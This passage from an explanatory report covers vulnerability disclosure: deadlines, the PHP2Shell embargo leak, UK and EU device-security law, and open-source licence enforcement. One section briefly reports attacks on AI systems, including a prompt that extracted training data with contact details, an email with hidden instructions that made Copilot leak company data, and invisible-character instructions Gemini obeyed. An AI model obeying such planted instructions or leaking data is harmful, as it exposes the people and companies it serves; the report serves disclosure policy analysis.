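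*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from the early 2000s to compare flaws that became public before a patch existed with flaws that did not. At any given moment, a maker whose flaw was public was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch as one whose flaw was still secret. Disclosure was not random, and the flaws that became public may have differed in ways the records do not capture. Still, the effect is large enough that it is hard to believe makers were indifferent to publication. The study also found that makers responded more slowly when the disclosure did not come from CERT/CC.

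A patch doesn't protect users until they receive it. In Schoen's data, engineers working on WebKit, the software at the core of Apple's browser, took about 12 days to write a patch and add it to the public code. Apple then took another 61 days, on average, to release it to users. During those two months, anyone who read the code could see what was wrong.

### Protecting the people who publish

Researchers can publish software flaws without a regulator's involvement, but a company can take them to court for it. In 2005 Cisco sued Michael Lynn, a researcher who had shown at a conference how to take over its routers. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped three students from presenting flaws in its fare cards. A working group convened by the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed researchers in 2016. About 92% generally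 used some form of coordinated disclosure, and 60% named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a maker. The survey could not reach people who had already given up, so the deterrent effect may have been larger.

Volunteers and companies responded by writing model policies in which an organisation promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, worked on one. He told Open Source Security (2026) that writing it was a design problem, because the text had to be readable, legally complete and protective of both sides. CISA turned this private norm into a government rule in 2020, when it used much of the wording in a directive to federal civilian agencies. Election officials adopted the language too.

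In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. The research must aim to test, investigate or correct a security flaw and must avoid harming people. A researcher who threatens to publish unless the company pays gets no protection. The policy does not stop a company from suing or a state prosecutor from bringing charges, and the department can change it without Congress. Still, it removed much of the danger. Disclosure had been working for two decades by then, but the researchers enforcing it had faced a legal risk that the state could have lifted much earlier.

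### AI shortens the life of a secret

A 90-day wait made sense if a flaw was likely to stay secret for 90 days. In November 2026, two of the organisations that report the most serious flaws gave up that assumption within three days of each other.

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the maker, whether or not the maker has fixed it, with no grace period. It had previously allowed users an extra 30 days to install a patch before it published. The deadline drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Silvanovich argued that the extra 30 days now offer false comfort, because attackers may need almost no time after a patch appears. The team is also finding several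 flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others, for reports made from 1 January 2027.

| Policy | In force from | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | October 2000 | 45 |
| Project Zero | 2014 | 90 |
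| Anthropic, high and critical severity | 1 January 2027 | 30 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 1 January 2027 | 45 |
| Project Zero | 2 February 2027 | 60 |
| Project Zero | 3 January 2028 | 30 |

Software makers objected to an immediate cut in the deadline when Project Zero consulted them. Publishing before they had sped up their processes would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. Engineers might fix a minor flaw that had a deadline before a more serious one that didn't. A maker that couldn't meet the deadline might also stop trying, and publication would then hurt its customers without changing its behavior. Project Zero chose the gradual schedule in response.

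Anthropic's policy is more flexible. The company will agree to a longer timetable for some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure. It also disclosed that some serious flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after it had reported them, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Software makers have less reason to fear a deadline if an earlier one passed without consequence. Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich saw no reason to allow more time for milder flaws, because severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Neither organisation published a rate of rediscovery, which is needed to work out how short the deadline should be.

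In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptographer who used to lead security for the Go programming language, concluded that volunteer maintainers may no longer owe security reports special treatment, and admitted to finding the idea uncomfortable. Valsorda started from the rule that maintainers owe nothing to a stranger who sends a suggestion. Security reports were an exception because the reporter gave maintainers an insight they lacked and kept quiet while they worked on a repair. In return, maintainers answered quickly and gave credit. Now almost anyone, including attackers, can get the same insight from a model, so the insight is no longer scarce and the reporter's silence protects less. The scarce skill is telling real flaws from false alarms, and an unknown reporter can't help much with that.

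Red Hat, which distributes and supports open-source software for large organisations, defends coordination. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argued that AI's speed cannot replace a process built on human trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) argued in more detail that after someone finds a flaw, specialists still have to confirm it, judge its effects, write a reliable repair and tell operators how to protect themselves. This answers only part of Valsorda's argument, because a flaw in one small program may need none of that preparation. The preparation is still necessary when thousands of companies repackage and run the affected software, even if a model found the flaw easily.

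### The PHP leak

The case of PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites, tested both views in October 2026. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of a serious memory flaw in 2024. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair, since each option broke something else and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw. No outsider had set a deadline, and work on the repair stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay a "structural failure".

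On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz did so on 24 August. The three teams were not fully independent, because Calif was working in an OpenAI programme and, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), using an OpenAI model. Still, the rediscovery is striking, because the flaw had been in PHP for more than a decade and all three teams reported it within two weeks. The Foundation made the repair its top priority on the day of the first reports.

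The parties agreed on an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret until a shared release date. They gave the patch early to some distributors and hosting companies and planned to release it publicly on 22 October. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes how the embargo failed. On 20 October the catalogue numbers of the two flaws leaked, and PHP moved the release up to 21 October. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of an attack. At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the new release time, the distributor Chainguard published software containing the patch, which attackers could analyse to learn what it fixed.

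Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by saying that attacks had begun, and later apologised for the stress it caused PHP's maintainers. The Foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit. Both may have been right. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported attempted attacks from 17 October, and some attackers evidently had a private method. Companies also differ on when an embargo ends. Chainguard's policy is to stop waiting when there is evidence of attacks, while Red Hat discloses immediately after any public leak. A norm that depends on companies acting together is fragile if each has its own rule for when to stop waiting.

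A company that breaks an embargo may not get advance notice next time. Space Rogue (2026), a veteran hacker, complained in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* about a different firm that published six hours early, and warned that the industry remembers who can't be trusted. But embargoes used to involve so few parties that they knew one another. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky kept a flaw in the internet's address system secret among many companies until their patches were ready, then asked other researchers not to speculate in public. The details still leaked 13 days after the patches came out. Lorenc said his team heard only that a PHP bug was coming and used an AI model to find it that same night.

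This makes an earlier experiment look riskier. In 2025 Project Zero began to announce which product had a flaw within about a week of reporting it, so that companies relying on the product could prepare. Willis called the announcement an alert and not a blueprint, because it gave no technical details. A year later, a skilled team with a good model may need only that alert to build an attack. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the same argument from the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who wants projects to patch and release faster because AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks.

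The early damage was smaller than many had feared. More than 30 British government services went offline as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that on 22 October officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful attack despite millions of attempts. Six days later, Corvin (2026) described 24 compromised firewalls in four countries and a breach of a network linked to the US government in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) judged that the embargo had largely held and had probably prevented many break-ins, though he also credited luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The largest hosting companies had a head start, and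 the secret lasted about ten weeks among a growing number of people, but nobody can say how many attacks that prevented.

OpenAI and its partners also brought in the White House and CISA before the release, and OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage process in which responders notify governments after the affected companies have begun to prepare, according to Zorz. Maintainers would still make the final decision about who is told early.

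### Volunteers on the receiving end

People who set deadlines assume that the maker could repair the flaw sooner if it wanted to, but many maintainers of open-source software are unpaid and limited by time. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) counted 15 confirmed vulnerabilities published between 1 July and mid-October and 106 reports, about seven times as many, that the team closed because they were wrong, duplicated another report or could not be reproduced. A person has to try to reproduce each report, and ruling out a false one written by a model can take as long as confirming a real one.

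Keeping a flaw secret adds to the work of fixing it. Bressers (2026) explained in *Dear Open Source Developers* that a maintainer under an embargo can't use the project's public code repository or automated tests, can't ask the community to review the fix, and must remember who knows about which flaw. The widely used data transfer tool curl now asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, like ordinary bugs, a change Bressers supports. Earlier in the year, curl had stopped taking security reports for a month. Bressers conceded that public reports may help attackers and called his own expectations speculation.

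A company that misses a deadline can lose sales, but a volunteer has none to lose and can stop maintaining the software altogether, so a shorter deadline mainly shifts risk to users. Money and finished patches would help more. Teams that use AI to find flaws have begun to supply some of both. Anthropic includes a patch or workaround with its reports where possible and agrees a pace with a project before sending it many findings. PHP still needed more repairs after its October release. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported that someone had published another flaw two days after that release, and PHP announced the repair nearly four weeks later. The update fixed seven critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete October repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

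### Flaws in AI systems

Researchers have tried to apply the disclosure norm to flaws in AI systems. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever eventually made it output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed making such reporting routine. Testers would fill in a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of harms, not only security, and promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Testers need that promise because developers' terms of use often forbid what they have to try, and a developer can close a tester's account without going to court. A shared centre would pass reports on to everyone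 affected, because a trick that works on one model often works on others, and deployers need to know about it too.

The law protects these testers less than it protects other security researchers. The Justice Department's 2022 policy covers work on security flaws, but it is unclear whether that includes testing for racial bias. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research into harmful AI behaviour, and the Librarian of Congress did not grant one.

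Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for jailbreaks related to biological weapons required testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement is defensible for such dangerous material, but it also takes away researchers' right to publish, the only sanction they have ever had. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as prompt injection, but excluded ordinary jailbreaks. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard promise of legal protection for AI testers that companies can choose to adopt.

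A deadline is hard to apply when a researcher and a company disagree about whether there is anything to fix. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and gave it a catalogue number and a critical severity rating. The same year the security firm FireTail reported that Google's Gemini would follow instructions written in invisible characters. Google declined to treat this as a security bug, arguing that an attacker would have to trick a user. Google's AI bounty also excludes jailbreaks, which the company asks people to report through its products instead. A practical reason for the exclusion is that developers can train a model to refuse one wording and still leave it open to others, so it is often unclear what would count as a complete fix.

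Deployers' own mistakes are harder still for outsiders to find. A researcher can take apart a copy of a PDF reader at home, but testing a bank's agent means sending hostile instructions to a live service, and a successful attack might move a real customer's money. A researcher who does this without the bank's permission could be sued, even if they mean well.

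## Britain's voluntary code for connected devices and the law that followed

The disclosure norm developed among professional software developers and security researchers. During the 2010s, makers of baby monitors, door locks and washing machines began connecting their products to the internet, and many of these companies had never dealt with a security researcher. Someone who discovered how to watch strangers through a baby monitor might find nobody at the company to tell.

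Insecure devices often harm people other than their owners. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, largely by trying a short list of factory-set passwords, and attackers used them to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. A hijacked camera can keep filming as usual, so its owner has no reason to complain or switch brands. The maker therefore gains little from preventing such attacks.

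### The code of 2018

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code for makers of consumer devices, the *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security*. The code has 13 guidelines and gives priority to three: no shared default passwords such as "admin", a public contact point for people who find flaws, and security updates for a stated minimum period. The government took the second guideline from the security profession, along with the customary 90-day limit for dealing with a report. It acknowledged that coordinated disclosure was not yet established among device makers and that some might be wary of researchers.

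A company that ignored the code faced no penalty. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the government at first wanted the industry to regulate itself, but too few companies seemed to be adopting the code and devices were still insecure. The government held a series of consultations and then legislated. Device makers following these consultations could see a law coming, so there was some legal pressure even while the code was voluntary.

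### What the law requires

Parliament passed the law in December 2022, and its requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), from the government department then responsible, calls it the world's first legislation on the security of connected consumer products. The detailed rules, in the UK government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), cover only the code's three priorities:

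- Each device must have its own password, or let the user choose one. Makers may not simply number them "password1", "password2" and so on.
- The maker must publish a contact point for reporting flaws and state when a reporter will get an acknowledgement and progress updates.
- The maker must publish the minimum period for which it will supply security updates, and may not shorten it later.

These rules are modest, setting no minimum length for the update period and no deadline for repairing a reported flaw. They also rely on professional standards. A maker can meet the reporting rule by following parts of ISO/IEC 29147, the international disclosure standard, and publishing how and when it will respond. The password rule refers to the care a skilled cryptographer would ordinarily take. Without two decades of professional practice, officials would have had much less to copy.

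The UK Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* also places duties on retailers. A shop may not sell a connected product without a statement of compliance from the maker, or sell one that it knows or believes breaks the rules. If it learns of a breach later, it must contact the maker and notify the regulator, and it must try to stop further sales if the maker seems unlikely to fix the problem. These duties help the regulator control imports, because it can reach a British shop more easily than a factory abroad. But the statement of compliance records only the maker's own opinion that it has complied, and the law does not require an independent test.

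The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues. The regulator can also order a company to stop selling a product or to recall it.

Many companies were not ready for the April deadline. Vigilance Security Magazine reported that SafeShark checked 124 products around that time and failed 92 of them. SafeShark sells compliance testing, so it has an interest in finding problems. Only 41% of the makers' websites explained how to report a flaw.

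### Eight years of counting

The best evidence on how device makers responded comes from the security company Copper Horse. Every year since 2018, it has counted the makers that offer a public way to report flaws, and the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes the results. The researchers look up best-selling connected products at large online retailers around the world, add the makers to their sample and search each maker's website for a disclosure policy. They remove makers that close or stop selling connected devices. Each maker counts once, so a household name has the same weight as a firm with a single product.

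David Rogers, a co-author of the series, also drafted the government's code, as he recounted in *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*. He therefore has a stake in the answer, but Copper Horse publishes the full data set, so anyone can check it.

Two studies also report a stricter test based on the British law. To pass, a maker must have a vulnerability disclosure policy and give some idea of when it will respond (Neve and Rogers, 2024, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT*; Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*).

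| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws | Makers passing the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | |
| 2019 | 13.3% | |
| 2020 | 18.9% | |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% (90 of 332) | |
| 2023 | 24.0% (107 of 446) | 9.4% (42) |
| 2024 | 35.6% (163 of 458) | 21.2% (97) |
| 2025 | 40.5% (199 of 491) | 27.7% (136) |

The 27.7% is not a compliance rate for Britain, because the sample is worldwide and includes makers that may sell nothing there.

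In 2018, nine in ten makers of connected consumer devices had no vulnerability disclosure policy, which anyone with a web browser could check. This did not hurt the makers, since hardly anyone reads a disclosure policy before buying a household device. Makers that sell connected equipment to businesses did much better. Of the 48 that Copper Horse tracks, 44 had a policy in 2025, although the British law covers only consumer products. Business customers are more likely to ask about security before they sign a contract. The 48 are a small selection and may be unusually careful firms, but their record suggests that the norm can spread without a statute where buyers insist on it.

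### Whether the law caused the rise

The headline figures show no clear effect from the law. The share of makers with a policy rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and by 4.5 a year from 2022 to 2025. Extending the earlier trend to 2025 gives 40.2%, almost exactly the actual figure.

But the researchers enlarged the sample by 114 makers in 2023, and the number with a policy grew by only 17, so the added makers were probably less careful than those already in the sample. Measured from 2023, the share with a policy rose by more than eight points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. Part of that rise may come from makers leaving the sample, if firms that go out of business are less likely to have had a policy. Whether the law appears to have had an effect therefore depends on the starting year.

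The number of makers passing the stricter test, which requires a policy that includes response times, more than doubled in 2024, from 42 to 97, and reached 136 a year later. Over those two years, the number with any policy rose by 92, while the number whose policy left out response times fell from 65 to 63. If makers had only been gradually adopting a general norm, some of the growth should have been in policies without response times. Practically all of it was in the kind that British law requires. International standards also encourage makers to keep people who report security flaws informed, so the law may not be the only cause, but the timing fits it well.

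Neve and Rogers found references to the law on the websites of TP-Link, Logitech, Yale and several other makers. On the day the law took effect, Hoover blocked new customers from enrolling in one of its older apps and gave the law as its reason.

Results by country should help, because only British shops had duties under the British law. For each shop, the researchers checked whether the makers of its popular connected products had a disclosure policy. They increased the number of British shops from three to six in 2024, so the table includes only Amazon UK, Currys and John Lewis, which they checked every year.

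| Shops | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (3) | 56% (23 of 41) | 69% (31 of 45) | 87% (39 of 45) |
| EU (5) | 57% (38 of 67) | 61% (43 of 70) | 77% (58 of 75) |
| United States (3) | 38% (22 of 58) | 45% (29 of 64) | 78% (35 of 45) |

In 2024 British shops gained 13 points, against five in the EU and seven in the United States, as one would expect if the law was working. In 2025 American shops gained 32 points, although the United States had only a voluntary labelling scheme. Some of that jump arose because the researchers began to check no more than 15 makers per shop, which cut Walmart's count from 29 to 15 and probably removed its more obscure brands. The British law may also have helped American shoppers, since a maker that writes a policy for Britain usually posts it on a public website. If so, the law is more effective than the comparison suggests, but the comparison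 cannot show by how much.

The evidence suggests that the law changed what well-known brands publish. The evidence on whether it affected the rest of the market is much weaker.

### Pages that nobody answers

A published policy is useful only if someone reads the reports. Casio offered no way to report a flaw in 2023. By 2024 it had a reporting page that cited the British law, but the form was locked to anyone outside the company. Casio still passed the stricter test, which checks what a maker has published, not whether it works. In 2025 Panesar and colleagues found that a link printed in Tefal's product manuals led nowhere.

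They also found that many new policies were in the legal section of a website or could be found only through a search engine, so a researcher in a hurry may miss them. Weber, which makes barbecues, seems to have adopted its policy because of legislation. It met the response times recommended by HackerOne, the bounty company that handles its reports, in only 33% of cases. The exercise-bike maker Peloton met them in 11%. Some of those reports may have concerned hardware faults that take a long time to investigate. Six makers' policies ruled out publishing flaws at all, which removes the threat that made software companies fix theirs.

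Microsoft learned to handle reports of security flaws through years of argument with researchers who could embarrass it. A company that makes internet-connected barbecues and gets its disclosure policy from its lawyers hasn't had that experience, and the British rules don't require it to fix the flaws that people report.

### The makers that nobody can name

Panesar and colleagues projected that every maker would have a policy by about 2040 if the trend continued, compared with 2045 in the previous year's projection. It is doubtful that the last makers will adopt at the same pace as the earlier ones, as both projections assume. Of the 68 makers new to the sample in 2025, only 16 (24%) had a policy, compared with 43% of the makers already in it. If new firms without policies keep arriving, the share could level off well below 100%. In addition, five makers that had a policy in 2024 had none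 in 2025. New laws could, however, bring full coverage much sooner. Australia has applied similar rules to new devices since March 2026.

Some holdouts are hard to identify. On Walmart's American website, the researchers found a GPS vehicle tracker with no brand name. Another connected product carried the brand Teewix, whose own website appeared to sell trousers. Professional disapproval cannot influence a company that has no reputation to protect, and a regulator would not know whom to fine. Making retailers responsible is a sensible answer, but products from makers without a policy are still on sale in Britain. In 2025, every popular maker that the researchers checked at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, but only nine of 15 at Amazon UK did.

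### Europe's broader law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers nearly all software and hardware with a digital element, whether sold to households or businesses. Cars, aircraft and medical devices are among the exceptions because they have their own rules. From 11 December 2027, makers must have a coordinated disclosure policy, repair flaws without delay and, in most cases, support a product for at least five years. The largest fines will be €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities will be able to remove products from the market.

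Parts of the Act already apply. The provisions on the bodies that will assess products took effect in June 2026, and a duty to report attacks followed on 11 September. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), the reports go to a national incident response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Makers submit them through a shared website that opened on the day the duty began.

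Companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) noted in *Get Ready*. The new duty also widens the group that knows about a flaw before it is fixed, which coordinated disclosure tries to keep small. The Act requires companies to tell officials within a day, and the first national team to receive the report normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. That team can delay sharing it on security grounds only in exceptional circumstances.

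When Panesar and colleagues asked experts what the Act requires, the answers differed, and some experts confused this duty with the separate requirement to accept reports from researchers. Panesar and colleagues also criticised the Act's draft technical standard on handling flaws, which they thought had been written without help from security researchers. The draft would let a maker give its ordinary customer service address as the contact point, so a researcher's warning could go to someone who arranges refunds.

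### Enforcement so far

Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law on connected devices, but none of the actions it published for October 2025 to March 2026 was taken under that law. They concerned products such as fire-resistant doors, toys that could choke a child, flammable soap, and a network cable that OPSS banned for failing a fire test. The list for the preceding six months has headings only for construction products and product safety.

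The regulator may still have been active. It closed more than 14,000 cases of all kinds in 2025–26, mostly through advice and support, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, and informal advice to a camera maker might never appear on a public list. Another law firm, CMS, describes the regulator's approach to connected devices as "proportionate and pragmatic". Well-known brands and shops apparently responded to the law without seeing anyone fined, perhaps because their lawyers treat a legal duty as binding however likely an inspection is. Firms without lawyers may be waiting to see whether breaches are penalised.

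EU authorities cannot yet use the Act to punish a maker for having no disclosure policy, because the duty to have one starts in December 2027. The reporting duty is less than three months old. British officials have begun an interim review of their own law and sought companies' views at a meeting in August 2026, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026). The government must publish its first full review by April 2029.

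## Open-source licences as community rules backed by copyright

Britain had to pass a new law to make its code for connected devices enforceable. Programmers who give away their software have managed without one since the 1980s. They write their rules into a licence, and courts can enforce the licence through copyright, which already existed. (Web publishers now hope to use copyright against AI crawlers.)

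The best-known of these licences is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the programmer Richard Stallman first published in 1989. It covers Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers and many televisions and routers.

1. Copyright protects her code as soon as she writes it. With a few exceptions, nobody else may copy, change or distribute it.
2. She publishes it under the GPL, which lets anyone do all three, even for money.
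3. The permission has conditions. A company that sells routers containing the program must make the source code, the version that programmers can read and edit, available to buyers. That includes the company's own changes to the program, and buyers get the same rights under the same licence.
4. If the company sells the routers and keeps the source code secret, it loses its permission. Its copies then infringe Maya's copyright, and she can ask a court to stop the sales.

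The company cannot avoid the licence's terms by saying it never agreed to them, because without the licence it had no right to copy the program. This arrangement is called copyleft. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache, require much less, mainly that anyone who passes on the code keeps the licence text and copyright notices with it.

The GPL's conditions apply when somebody distributes the software. A bank that changes a GPL program and runs it only on its own computers does not have to share the source code, and it may use the program for any purpose. Traditional open-source licences therefore place few limits on how a deployer behaves.

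### A condition or a promise

For years nobody could be sure that an American court would enforce such a licence. A case about model-train software largely settled the matter. Robert Jacobsen managed a group of volunteers who wrote DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips that control model trains. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing product that included parts of DecoderPro. It left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that DecoderPro's licence, the Artistic License, required.

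The first court treated those requirements as contractual promises, and the usual remedy for breaking such a promise is money for what the other side lost. Jacobsen had charged nothing for DecoderPro, and both sides accepted that there might be no way to calculate his loss. The court also refused to order the company to stop, because a breach of contract alone did not imply the kind of harm that justifies an injunction. Jacobsen could therefore have won his case without receiving any remedy.

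The Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) overturned that decision. The licence allowed people to change and distribute the code "provided that" they met its terms, and under California law those words normally create a condition. Anyone who distributes the code without meeting the condition is outside the licence and infringes copyright. The judges also rejected the argument that free software developers have no economic interest to protect. Jacobsen's notices directed users back to his project, where some might improve the code. The appeal court left the lower court to decide whether to grant an injunction. The parties settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000.

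The distinction changes S, the loss a violator faces. Suppose complying with the GPL would cost a router maker 20 and bring it no benefit. If the worst outcome is contract damages for a free program, S is close to zero and the maker can ignore the licence even if discovery is certain. If a court can halt sales worth 2,000, a 1% chance of discovery is enough to make compliance worthwhile.

### How the licences spread

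Most programmers never had to write a licence. From 1998 the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, kept a list of licences that met its definition of open source, and most projects picked one of a handful. A programmer could choose one without hiring a lawyer, and a company lawyer who had read the MIT licence once didn't have to study it again for each new project that used it. GitHub added a menu of standard licences in 2013, and programmers came to expect a file called LICENSE at the top of every project.

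Companies that used thousands of free components had to keep track of their licence terms. Many set up compliance teams to decide which licences their programmers may use. Google, for instance, bans code under the AGPL, a stricter relative of the GPL that also covers modified programs offered as online services. Scanning tools do much of the checking. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such tool, ScanCode, compares a project's files with more than 32,000 licence texts and variants. A shared format called SPDX lets a supplier list the licence of every part in a product.

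Including licence information is common but far from universal. Earlier studies that Jewitt and colleagues cite found that 7% to 15% of packages in three large software libraries had incomplete licence information, and that 34% of GitHub projects had no licence file.

### Restraint among the enforcers

Only copyright holders can use the remedy that Jacobsen won, and most of them have no wish to sue. In 2015 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces the GPL on behalf of developers, and Stallman's Free Software Foundation published *The Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement*, based on guidelines from 2001. According to the principles, most violations are mistakes, so enforcers should check a report carefully, contact the company in private, help it comply, and sue only as a last resort. They may ask to be paid for their time, since a company that would only have to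 comply late has no reason to read the licence before somebody complains. But they must not put money ahead of compliance or accept payment to overlook a violation.

Enforcement on these terms does not pay for itself. In *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work*, Kühn and Sandler (2016) reported that the charity's settlements usually did not cover even its staff costs, and that it had received no enforcement revenue since its 2012 financial year. Donations covered part of the shortfall.

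Patrick McHardy, a developer of Netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic, took a different approach in Germany. Companies accused of infringement there often sign a promise to pay a penalty for any later breach, so an enforcer who finds a second breach can collect the penalty. Companies that McHardy approached accused him of putting money first, although Kühn and Sandler admitted that few facts were public. The charity spent two years trying to discuss the matter with him before it criticised him publicly. The other Netfilter developers suspended him from their core team and took him to court in 2020. Under a settlement announced in January 2022, he can enforce the licence only if a majority of the team's active members support it.

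Under Axelrod's metanorm, people punished those who let violations pass. The Linux developers had the opposite problem. They thought a colleague punished violations too eagerly, and they needed a court to restrain him.

Companies also wanted restraint in enforcement. Version 2 of the GPL, which Linux uses, permanently ends a violator's permission at the first breach, which gives an aggressive enforcer a strong bargaining position. Version 3, from 2007, restores the rights of a first-time violator who promptly fixes the problem. According to Red Hat's *Collaboration in open source license enforcement* (2018), 24 companies had promised to give violators of version 2 a similar chance. These companies ship a lot of GPL code written by other people, so they would benefit if everyone enforced the licence gently.

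### The Vizio case

A lawsuit in California may decide whether ordinary customers can enforce the GPL. In 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, bought a Vizio television that runs Linux and asked for the source code. According to *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, by the law firm Baker Botts, the charity considered Vizio's responses inadequate and sued in 2021. It is suing as a television owner, not as an author of the software. It argues that the GPL is also a contract between Vizio and Linux's developers, and that buyers can enforce it because it gives them rights. The charity therefore wants the court to treat the licence as a set of promises, the reading that nearly lost Jacobsen his case. It is asking for source code, which a court can order Vizio to hand over, so it has less need to put a price on its loss.

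In December 2023 the judge denied Vizio's request to end the case without a trial. Two years later the judge ruled that version 2 of the GPL does not oblige Vizio to let owners install modified software on their televisions. The charity called this ruling irrelevant because, it said, it had never made the claim the judge rejected. It still argues that owners should get the scripts Vizio used for installation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, publicly celebrated the ruling (Corbet, 2026, *GPLv2 and installation requirements*). The charity and Torvalds thus disagree about what version 2 requires, 35 years after it appeared.

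In February 2026 the judge left the main question, whether a buyer can sue, for trial. The jury will also have to consider a simpler argument from the Software Freedom Conservancy, which says that a menu on the television offered the source code on request and that one of the charity's employees accepted the offer through Vizio's customer support. The trial has been postponed from January to August 2026, and then to a date the charity lists only as "late 2026".

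A trial court's decision would not bind other courts, but a win for the buyer would encourage other buyers to sue. A manufacturer would then have to consider possible lawsuits from millions of customers, as well as from a few thousand developers who mostly prefer not to sue.

### Licences that forbid uses

Some AI developers have adapted copyleft to control what people do with their models. A behavioural-use licence lets anyone download, change and share a model but forbids the uses it lists. The most common family is the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) identified 22 kinds of clause and found that almost all the licences it examined restrict discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. These licences do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which does not allow restrictions on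 fields of use.

The restrictions are meant to stay in force when the model is passed on. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains the terms for a code-writing model built by an open research project. Anyone who shares the model, or a modified version, must include the same or similar restrictions in their own legal terms. They must also keep the model card, a document describing the model, and provide one at least as good for a modified version. Unlike the GPL, such a licence sets rules for deployers. If everyone complied, the ban on discrimination would still bind a landlord who got the model from the fifth company in a chain.

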